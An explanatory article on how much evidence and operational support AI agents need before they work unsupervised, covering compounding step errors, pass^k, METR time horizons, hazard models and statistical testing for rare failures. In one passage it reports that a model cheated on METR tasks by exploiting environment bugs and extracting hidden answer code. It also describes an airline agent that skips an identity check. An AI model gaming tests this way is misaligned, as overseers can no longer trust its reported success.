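# Reliability and support requirements for AI agents that work without supervision

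## Supervised and unsupervised agents, capability and reliability

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with tools such as a web browser, database or code interpreter. Businesses use agents to write software, answer customers and carry out research. Some agents work with a person who can correct them, while others act alone and their mistakes take effect immediately. Engineers, managers and regulators all need to consider how much evidence and what safeguards an agent needs before it acts alone, and the answer depends first on how the agent runs.

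There is no agreed definition of an agent, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, acknowledges in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), but the competing definitions are similar. Anthropic cites the programmer Simon Willison, who defines an agent as a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *A practical guide to building agents*, a manual from ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, describes an agent as having three parts: a model, tools and instructions. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text in response to text. The tools are functions that let that text have effects.

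Suppose that an online shop receives 10,000 refund requests a month and uses an agent to handle them. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The software around the model combines the shop's refund policy, the customer's message and a list of tools into a prompt. The tools can look up orders, check identity, pay refunds and pass the case to an employee. The model responds with the name of a tool and the inputs for it. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt, and the model then produces its next output. This cycle repeats until the run meets an exit condition, such as a final reply to the customer, an error or a limit on the number of turns. Under OpenAI's definition, a chatbot that only quotes the refund policy is not an agent, because the model does not control the workflow. A wrong sentence from such a chatbot usually does no harm until somebody relies on it,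 whereas a wrong call to the refund tool pays out money.

### Degrees of supervision

Researchers graded automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating agents that companies build in-house, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea machines. The car industry has its own scale for driving automation, SAE J3016.

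*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels, defined by the role the user keeps. In the shop, an employee acting as an *operator* runs each case and asks the agent for help, perhaps to find the order. A *collaborator* divides the work with the agent and can take over at any point. A *consultant* may be unable to take over, but the agent asks for their advice and preferences as it works. The agent contacts an *approver* only when it cannot proceed or has reached an action that needs consent. An *observer* can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

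Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability. Developers can require a highly capable agent to consult the user before every action, or let an agent with modest capabilities run alone on a simple, well-defined task. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from the range of tools an agent can use. An agent that can only call a calculator can do little damage, however long it runs unsupervised.

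The most important distinction for the shop's customers is whether a person sees an action before it takes effect. If nobody does, the deployment is unsupervised. Under full approval, an employee confirms every lookup, message and payment. Under review of finished work, the agent completes the case and an employee inspects the result. This works for software, because new code can wait in a draft until someone accepts it. It works for refunds only if the payment waits too. If the money has already left, the inspection is an audit and the deployment is unsupervised. Under review by exception, the agent acts alone except in listed circumstances. OpenAI recommends calling in a person after repeated failure, such as several attempts that have not established what the customer wants, and for high-risk actions, such as large refunds. If a limit of $500 sends 500 of the 10,000 requests to an employee,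 the other 9,500 are unsupervised.

Most agents are not fully autonomous, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks. Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. That figure is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes reported a human where there was none. People also give agents more autonomy as they gain experience. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they partly replaced manual approval with monitoring.

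### Assisting a person and replacing the person's check

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. The difference is who has to deal with its failures.

Suppose, to use invented but plausible figures, that a shop receives 10,000 refund requests a month, and that an employee needs ten minutes to settle one by hand or two minutes to check the agent's proposal. Settling them all by hand takes about 1,670 hours. With the agent, checking takes about 330 hours and redoing the 1,000 cases the agent gets wrong takes another 170. The shop saves 70% of the labour, and if the employees catch every mistake, no customer gets the wrong outcome. Without the check, the shop also saves the remaining 500 hours, but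 1,000 customers a month, about 33 a day, get the wrong outcome. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the wide adoption of coding assistants, which are far from perfectly reliable, to this kind of human checking.

All of this assumes that reviewers check what they approve, and figures in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) cast doubt on that. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those prompts presumably concern harmless commands, so the rate alone proves little. But the company also commissioned a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The detection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

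Anthropic published the study in support of replacing manual approval with an automatic check, and the testers might have taken more care on their own projects. Still, the result fits an earlier concern from Feng and colleagues about approvers who disengage and rubber-stamp. If the shop's employees did no better than the testers, they would stop one or two of every ten harmful refunds that reached them. Removing such a weak check would reduce safety less than the word "supervised" suggests. The shop also cannot count its reviewers as a safeguard until it has measured what share of harmful refunds they catch.

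### Capability and reliability

Capability is what an agent can do at least some of the time under test conditions. Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably it performs, and how limited the harm is when it fails. A single successful run proves that an agent has a capability, but not that it is reliable.

By late 2026 agents are capable of a great deal. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. These are the company's own figures, and OpenAI cautioned that part of the gain may come from a change in which tasks its researchers delegate. Success also varied by task, with rates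 of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Companies already sell agents for unattended work. In October OpenAI launched Dots, agents that can work for a user around the clock, as Knudsen (2026) reported in *Open AI lanserer KI-agenter som kan jobbe for deg hele døgnet*. An agent that completes about a third of day-long research tasks alone is capable, but someone still has to check which tasks it completed.

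A high success rate doesn't show that an agent is reliable. Rabanser and colleagues contrast an agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks with one that succeeds 60% of the time on every task. Similarly, two refund agents could each handle 90% of 10,000 requests correctly. The first mishandles every gift-card purchase, a tenth of all requests, and nothing else, so the shop can send those cases to an employee and leave the other 9,000 to the agent. The second has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any request. Because no rule separates its good cases from its bad ones, the shop must either check all 10,000 or accept about 1,000 failures. The two agents have the same success rate despite this difference, which is why Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency, robustness, predictability and safety separately from accuracy.

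Engineers have long defined reliability as the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues hold that this definition does not yet transfer to agents. "Failure" is ambiguous when an agent reaches the right result by an unsafe route. The operational profile, meaning the mix of tasks and conditions that a system meets in real use, has no fixed boundary when an agent may encounter any web page or instruction. The conditions also change as software, data and users change. The refund agent's requests, however, concern one policy and leave records, so the shop can describe the operational profile far better than the owner of a general-purpose assistant could. Evidence for unsupervised use ought to be easiest to gather for narrow jobs like this.

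The distinction between capability and reliability could disappear as accuracy rises, since an agent that never fails is reliable. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in principle in *New Paper*, an essay on an earlier version of the study. But for high-stakes autonomous work, they want 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before the manner of failing ceases to matter. For the shop, that range runs from ten failures a month to one in ten months. The figures are their judgement rather than an experimental result, and a shop with low stakes could reasonably settle for less. By their standard, an agent with 90% accuracy is far from the point at which its operator could stop asking how it fails.

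### Failed tasks and harmful actions

A task fails when the agent does not achieve its goal. The refund agent might fail without doing harm if it reports that it cannot find the order and passes the case to an employee, which takes a few extra minutes. An action is harmful when it leaves somebody worse off, such as paying the wrong person or disclosing one customer's address to another. An agent can do harm even when it completes its task, for example if it pays the correct refund but sends the confirmation to a stranger.

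An agent can also break a rule without hurting anyone. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that skips the identity check because the caller gives a booking reference. The caller is the real account holder, so the task succeeds and no one is harmed, but an impostor who guessed a reference could get through the same way. For this reason they count rule violations separately from the harm they cause. A company that looked only at complaints would miss violations like this one.

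Severity is how bad the harm is, and it depends heavily on whether anyone can undo it. Anthropic graded coding sessions from 0 to 10, where 0 is a fully reversible action inside the user's own workspace, 7 is comparable to deleting rows from a live database, and 10 is irreversible damage to a whole company, such as a leak of all its source code. The shop can often reverse a $40 payment to the wrong card and can always afford it, but it cannot undo the disclosure of an address. Two agents with the same success rate may cause harm of very different severity. Rabanser and colleagues imagine one file-management agent that sometimes puts a document in the wrong folder and another that sometimes deletes documents for good.

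Anthropic's analysis of tool calls found that only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, but that was still roughly 8,000 actions in a sample of nearly a million. An agent that looks reliable in a small trial can likewise cause regular harm at high volume. Suppose the refund agent takes one harmful action per 1,000 requests. An employee who tried it on fifty requests would have about a 95% chance of seeing nothing wrong. At 10,000 requests a month, the agent would take about ten harmful actions. The shop might accept these if each were a misdirected $40 refund, since it would lose at most $400 a month, but if each exposed a customer's home address, they would be ten privacy breaches.

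### Two questions before the reviewer leaves

OpenAI's guide advises builders to rate each tool by factors such as reversibility and financial impact, and to have people oversee sensitive or irreversible actions until confidence in the agent's reliability grows. The guide doesn't specify how much confidence is enough or how to test for it. Anthropic has made an automatic check the default in Claude Code, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. So the shop must first decide what it needs to show about the agent before it removes the reviewer.

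No finite amount of evidence can guarantee a harm rate of zero, so the shop also has to ask what must replace the reviewer. Operational support means the people, procedures and technical safeguards that prevent, detect, stop and repair an agent's failures in use. A good reviewer did much of this work even though nobody had listed it as a duty. For refunds, support might consist of a cap on payments, an alarm for unusually high refunds, a switch that halts the agent, and an employee with the time and authority to recover money and write to the customer.

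Evidence of an agent's reliability and support for fixing its mistakes can substitute for each other up to a point. A shop that can reverse every wrong payment within an hour can start with weaker evidence than one that can't. But nobody can take back an address once the agent has disclosed it. For irreversible actions like this, the shop needs either much stronger evidence or an agent without the tool to take them.

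## Why success falls on longer and repeated tasks

The refund agent settles a request in a few steps. Reconciling a month of payments with the bank's records might take it hundreds, with nobody there to catch a mistake. A failure rate too small to notice on a single step can cause most jobs of that length to fail. The chance of at least one failure also grows when an agent repeats a short job many times.

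### Chains of steps

If an agent completes each step of a task with probability p, and the steps succeed or fail independently, it completes all n steps with probability p^n. *From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026), a position paper on software engineering, gives a common example in which an agent with a 95% chance of success per step completes a 20-step task about 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task about 82% of the time. To complete 99% of 20-step tasks, the agent could fail on only about one step in 2,000.

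The formula treats every error as final, but agents often recover. For example, a coding agent runs a test, sees that it fails and rewrites the code. If the agent notices and repairs half its errors, its effective failure rate per step drops from 5% to 2.5%, and success over 20 steps rises from 36% to 60%. If it repairs nine in ten, success reaches 90%, but this only helps with steps that the agent can undo.

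Errors also cluster. If the order database is down during 5% of runs, and every step fails in those runs while none fails in the others, the agent completes 95% of its steps and 95% of its tasks. Correlation raises success far above p^n in this example, although Alenezi calls p^n an upper bound in practice because errors are often correlated and can cascade. Cascades don't lower success below p^n either, provided that p is the chance of completing a step when everything before it has gone right, because the task has already failed by the time an error affects later steps. They can make a failed run more harmful, for instance when an agent opens the wrong customer's account and then changes it.

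Steps also differ in difficulty. Nineteen steps at 99.9% and one at 37% also give a success rate of about 36% overall. Averaging the step rates gives 97%, which wrongly implies that the agent will finish about half its tasks. The average also doesn't show that one hard step causes most of the failures and could be given to an employee. If the employee always gets it right, the success rate rises to 98%.

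### Repeated attempts at one task

When an agent attempts the same task k times, pass@k is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. Pass@k suits work in which a person or a test picks out the good attempt. Pass^k is the relevant measure for an unsupervised agent because all of its attempts take effect.

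To estimate pass^k or pass@k, a tester runs each task n times, where n is at least k, and counts the successes, c. The estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. This is the share of all sets of k runs in which every run succeeded. The estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). The tester then averages over tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) notes that the pass^k estimate is right on average if the runs of a task are independent. If an agent succeeds in six of eight runs, pass^4 is 15/70, or 0.21. Raising the observed 75% success rate to the fourth power would give 0.32, but this shortcut overstates pass^4 on average. Pass@4 for the same agent is 1, because any four of the eight runs include a success.

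Pass^k can tell apart two agents with the same average success rate. Suppose that agent A always solves the same 80% of tasks, while agent B has an 80% chance on every task. Over four attempts, A's pass^4 is still 0.80, while B's is 0.8^4, or 0.41. Pass@4 reverses the order, with 0.80 for A and 0.998 for B, so a company that chose by pass@4 would leave the less consistent agent to work alone. (Rabanser and colleagues score this difference as outcome consistency.)

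A and B also need different testing. If the shop wants an agent to run one particular job every night, a single trial is enough to show whether A can do it. A successful trial of B is much weaker evidence, because even with a 99% chance of success on that job each night, B would get through 30 nights without a failure only 74% of the time, and through a year less than 3% of the time.

Real agents fall between the two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran OpenAI's GPT-5 repeatedly on tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the agent always solved about a third of these tasks, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian, cited by Zhao, counted how often a model's repeated runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed. This happened in 83% of cases across METR's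 data, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Much of the apparent randomness in an average success rate therefore comes from differences between tasks.

### Measuring length in human time

Steps are awkward to count, since one agent may do in a single tool call what another does in ten. METR instead measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed professionals on most of them. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes three seconds. Speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. Each agent attempted each task about eight times, and software scored the results. The researchers then fitted this curve to each agent's results:

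success probability = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the agent's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 80% horizon is the task length at which this log-logistic curve crosses 80%. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. The models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

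A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can work alone. METR finds that agents typically finish tasks several times faster than people. METR would treat 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. By the same rule, the shop's 10,000 refunds are one short task repeated, and pass^k describes them better than a horizon does.

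Operators who want to leave an agent unsupervised would most like to know its 99% horizon, but METR doesn't report one. Kwa and colleagues could not confidently measure even a 95% horizon with their data. According to METR, measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. If one task in a hundred had a faulty scoring program, a perfect agent would appear to succeed 99% of the time.

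The tasks are also less demanding than much real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticises the benchmark partly by citing METR's own list of differences: software can score every task, no task involves other agents, and very few penalise mistakes. An agent that makes a mistake in such a test can often undo it and still pass, whereas the refund agent can't reverse a payment so easily.

### The constant-hazard model

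Nobody has measured the 99% horizon, so researchers have tried to infer it from the shape of the curve. The simplest proposal, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), comes from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. Ord assumed that each agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of a task, given no failure so far, stays the same throughout. Task length is measured by how long the work takes a human. Success then declines exponentially as tasks get longer, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

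With a constant hazard λ, the chance of completing a task of length t is e^(−λt). The longest task that the agent completes with probability q is therefore T(q) = −ln(q) / λ. Dividing this by the 50% horizon removes λ:

T(q) / T(0.5) = ln(q) / ln(0.5)

For q = 0.8 the ratio is 0.32, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. For q = 0.99 it is 0.0145, or about 1/70, and for q = 0.999 it is 0.00144, or about 1/700. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten. Ord estimated that, at the seven-month doubling time Kwa and colleagues measured, each additional nine would add about two years to the time needed to reach a given task length.

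Ord's evidence was that this curve, with one adjustable number, fits METR's data about as well as the log-logistic curve, which has two. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had horizons of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. The second is a quarter of the first, while the model predicts a third, a gap Ord judged to be within the noise. He suggested that the model fits because long tasks are chains of subtasks and agents recover poorly when one fails. The model did not fit the results for people. They succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks, from which the model predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual rate there was above 20%.

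### Whether the hazard falls during a task

Ord changed his view in February 2026, after a new analysis fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve. In this curve, the success rate on a task of length t is e^(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Every model had a k below 1, typically about 0.6, and people had a k of about 0.37. Ord concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents do better than his earlier model predicted on very long tasks, and worse than it predicted on tasks shorter than their 50% horizon.

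Short tasks matter most to anyone who needs high reliability. With k at 0.6, the 99% horizon is roughly 1/1,200 of the 50% horizon, far below the earlier 1/70. The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of curve. The log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord notes that the Weibull gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long. He leans towards the Weibull as more plausible before considering the data, but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

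Zhao objected in November that a horizon curve cannot show that the hazard falls within a task, because differences between tasks produce the same shape. Suppose the hazard is constant within each task, but half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. Average success is 72% on one-hour tasks, 56% on two-hour tasks, 41% on four-hour tasks and 29% on eight-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, success at eight hours would be the square of success at four, or 17%. The average falls more slowly because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy group. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

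The October success rates in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* also fell slowly as tasks got longer, from 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant risk of failure per hour, the rate would have fallen to about 21%. But the rates also varied widely with the type of work, so a mix of easy and hard tasks could explain the slow decline by itself.

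Zhao proves that a log-logistic curve with slope β is compatible with any within-task k of β or more. If the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, β is below 1, so the hazard within tasks could be falling, constant or rising.

This affects where an operator should put checks. If the hazard really falls during a task, an agent that has worked correctly for an hour is less likely to fail next than one that has just started, so checks belong early. If the hazard rises, a long job needs checks near its end or should be split into shorter jobs.

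#### What repeated runs add

Repeated runs can distinguish these cases, under some assumptions. In Zhao's model, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed equals the chance that a single run succeeds on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. This factor is 2 under a constant hazard (k = 1), about 1.41 if k is 2, and 4 if k is 0.5. A measured factor below 2 therefore suggests that the hazard rises with task length.

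Zhao applied this to two public releases of METR's data, with 170 and 228 tasks, using models with enough repeated runs. The stretch was not clearly more than double in any of the analyses that he counts as evidence, so he found no sign of a falling hazard. It was clearly less than double for all five of the most capable models in the older release. With Claude Opus 4.5, for example, requiring two successes was like making the task about 35% longer. The evidence was weaker in the newer release, where the stretch was clearly less than double for three of the five leading models that he could test in the same way, and for none of ten models when he used only tasks that METR had timed with people.

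The conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- Separate runs of a task are independent once its difficulty is fixed.
- The spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks.
- The number of times METR ran each task did not distort the sample.
- The average success curve is log-logistic.
- A long task behaves like a shorter one that carries on.

Zhao could not verify any of these assumptions from the data. The last is the hardest to accept, because METR never observed the same task at two lengths. If an eight-hour task is harder per minute than a one-hour task, the method gives a k above 1 even if the agent does not get worse as it works. His study gives more reason to doubt Ord's second conclusion than to accept the opposite one.

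### A 99% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview

METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to its chart in May 2026. The model's published horizons are at least 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%. The table treats 16 hours as exact and uses three curves to extend these figures to higher success rates. The constant-hazard curve has one adjustable number, so it is fitted only to the 50% point. The other two curves pass through both points.

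| Success rate | Constant hazard | Log-logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 h | 16 h | 16 h |
| 80% | 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min | 3 h 6 min |
| 90% | 2 h 26 min | 1 h 11 min | 1 h 3 min |
| 99% | 14 min | 4 min | 2 min |
| 99.9% | 83 s | 16 s | 4 s |

The log-logistic column comes from solving for β. The 80% horizon is 0.19 times the 50% horizon, and on a log-logistic curve that ratio equals 4^(−1/β), so β is about 0.84. The 99% horizon is then 99^(−1/β) times the 50% horizon of 16 hours, or about 4 minutes. Because 0.19 is below a quarter, Zhao's check also applies, and these two points aren't enough to tell whether the model's hazard falls or rises within a task.

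These numbers are not forecasts. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks, and "at least 16 hours" is a lower bound. If the true 50% horizon were 24 hours and the 80% horizon stayed the same, the 99% horizon would rise to 21 minutes under a constant hazard but fall below 2 minutes under the log-logistic curve. A longer 50% horizon could therefore raise or lower the 99% horizon, the estimate that matters for unsupervised work, depending on which curve is used, and the data can't show which is right.

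Other measurements near the limit are just as uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. The model had exploited bugs in the test environment, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was the highest METR had seen in a public model under that test setup. Such a run may count as a success on a benchmark but would leave a customer's problem unsolved.

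METR's newest horizon figures, published on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), come from a new suite that includes much longer tasks. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays press reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that week is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a constant hazard would put the 99% horizon at about 35 minutes. At that doubling rate, each extra nine of reliability would take about one year, compared with two in Ord's estimate.

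METR's update also tested work that calls for judgement by having models design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI's success rates suggest a 50% horizon of a few hours at most on its everyday research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay that draws on data from OpenAI and Google, argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. A horizon measured on one kind of work is therefore a poor guide to another, but the comparison doesn't show which difference is responsible, because the two sets of tasks differ in many ways besides length.

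### Experiments that vary the length directly

In a more direct test, *The illusion of diminishing returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2026) gave language models the same deliberately simple task at several lengths. The models received a list of words, each with a number attached, and instructions on which words' numbers to look up and add to a running total. They had the plan and the facts, so they could fail only in carrying out the steps.

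Accuracy per step fell as the job went on, partly because models made more mistakes once their earlier mistakes were in the text they were working from. Larger models completed more steps, but size alone did not remove this effect. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it. The paper's title refers to a consequence of p^n. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% looks like a marginal gain, but it lengthens the job that a model completes half the time from 69 steps to 693. However, keeping a running total is very different from handling refunds, and the experiment isolates one cause of failure without measuring how much it contributes in real work.

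Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models on four kinds of synthetic task and analysed 10,664 runs. In three of the tasks the models tracked balances, variables or edits to a piece of text. In the fourth the agent followed a hidden chain of links, using a tool at each link to find the next, so it could not plan the route in advance. A simulator that knew the right answer scored every run. These are the success rates of four of the models on the chain task:

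| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

Mittal also varied how much text the models had to handle while holding the number of operations constant. Shortening the history a model could see made success fall faster as tasks got longer. Giving all the operations in a single message lowered success overall but left the rate of decline about the same. He concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, and warns operators against trimming an agent's history to save money.

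The study has serious weaknesses. Its models are old by late 2026, and its tasks are artificial. The success rates on the chain task are all multiples of about 1/15, which suggests that each entry comes from only 15 runs. With 2 successes in 15 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 38%.

Mittal's data also don't support some of his conclusions. He reports an average reliability of 0.61 per step and uses it to project a 42% success rate over eight steps, but 0.61^8 is about 2%. He infers a rising hazard because average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. But that average includes steps taken after a run had gone wrong, and he finds that agents rarely recovered from an error, so accuracy would fall even if the chance of a first error never changed.

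The chain task still shows that extrapolating from shorter tasks can be misleading. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded on 87% of eight-step chains. If a sixteen-step chain were equivalent to two eight-step chains in a row, the model should have succeeded on about 76% of them. It succeeded on 13%, and the small sample can't explain a gap that wide. An operator whose jobs take sixteen steps therefore needs to test the agent on jobs of that length, with far more than fifteen runs.

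## How much testing shows that failures are rare

Neither fifteen nor fifty runs can establish that an agent is dependable. If the refund agent handles fifty requests without a harmful action, its true harm rate could still plausibly be almost 6%. At 10,000 requests a month, that would be nearly 600 harmful actions. A shop that wants to remove its reviewer has to work out how many clean runs would be enough.

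### Counting clean runs

Suppose the agent takes a harmful action on each request with probability p, independently of every other request. The chance that n requests in a row pass without one is (1 − p)^n. To claim with confidence C that the true rate is below p, the shop needs so many runs that an agent as bad as p would have only a 1 − C chance of a clean record. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives:

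n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

Showing at 95% confidence that an agent's failure rate is below p takes n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) runs without a failure, which is about 3/p when p is small. Showing that an agent takes fewer than one harmful action per 1,000 requests therefore takes about 3,000 clean runs, or about 4,600 at 99% confidence. The 95% describes the test rather than the agent. It means that an agent with a failure rate exactly at the limit would pass one time in twenty.

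If the shop sees k harmful actions in n runs, it can make the same claim only if an agent whose rate of harmful actions was exactly at the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of k or fewer. One harmful action raises the requirement to about 4,700 runs. The table shows how many runs are needed for each number of harmful actions allowed, and the chance of passing for two agents that both satisfy the claim.

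| Harmful actions allowed | Runs needed | Agent with 1 per 2,000 passes | Agent with 1 per 10,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 7,800 | 46% | 99% |

An agent that is twice as safe as the claim requires will usually fail the test. It has to be about ten times as safe to pass comfortably, and even then the shop should plan for more than 3,000 runs.

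The shop also has to decide how many harmful actions it will allow before the test starts. If it plans 3,000 runs and extends the test to 4,700 only when it sees one harmful action, an agent whose rate of harmful actions is right at the limit gets two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

Somebody must also check each run for harmful actions. At two minutes a run, checking 3,000 runs takes an employee 100 hours. If the employee notices only half of the harmful actions, finding none in those runs supports a claim of fewer than two per 1,000. Testers in Anthropic's study of dangerous commands caught only 13.6%. An employee who caught the same share would have to find no harmful actions in about 22,000 runs to support a claim of fewer than one per 1,000.

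### Driverless cars and flight software

The same formula requires many more trials when the failure is as rare as a traffic death. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, treated each mile as a trial and calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

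That distance is a lower bound, because it assumes the cars kill nobody. To estimate a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years and involve about 96 deaths. The calculation also assumes that every mile carries the same risk and that the human rate is exact. Less severe failures are far easier to test for. American drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show a rate at least that low.

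Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove driverless cars safe by test-driving them before release. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) acknowledges that it could be impossible to measure the cars' safety accurately until a great many were on the road.

Aviation has a stricter target of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. The official requirement for civil aircraft left out software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, saw no good reason for the exemption. The target isn't excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

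Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a program that may have only a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They assumed that the program has the same small chance of failing on every input and that testers run it at its normal speed. One computer would run for about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before it failed once. Ten thousand computers running side by side would take 114 years on average to produce one failure, and one failure is too few for a sound estimate.

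When engineers repair faults during testing, each repair removes less risk than the last, because common faults show up early and the ones that remain are rare. Littlewood and Strigini examined the test record of a command-and-control system that was repaired after each failure. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

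According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding level, but also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### What prior evidence can add

Testers rarely start in complete ignorance. They may know how an earlier version of the system performed or how its makers built it. In a Bayesian treatment, the tester expresses this knowledge as a probability distribution over the failure rate and then updates it with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini used a distribution with two parameters, a and b. After a failure-free period t₀, the probability of surviving a further period t is:

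((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

For a tester with no prior knowledge, they set a to 1 and b to 0, which reduces the probability of no failure to t₀ / (t₀ + t). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure then has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without one. If the shop counts requests instead of hours, a refund agent that has handled 3,000 requests without a harmful action has only a 23% chance of handling the next month's 10,000 without one. This is consistent with the earlier claim, because a harm rate below one per 1,000 can still produce several harmful actions a month.

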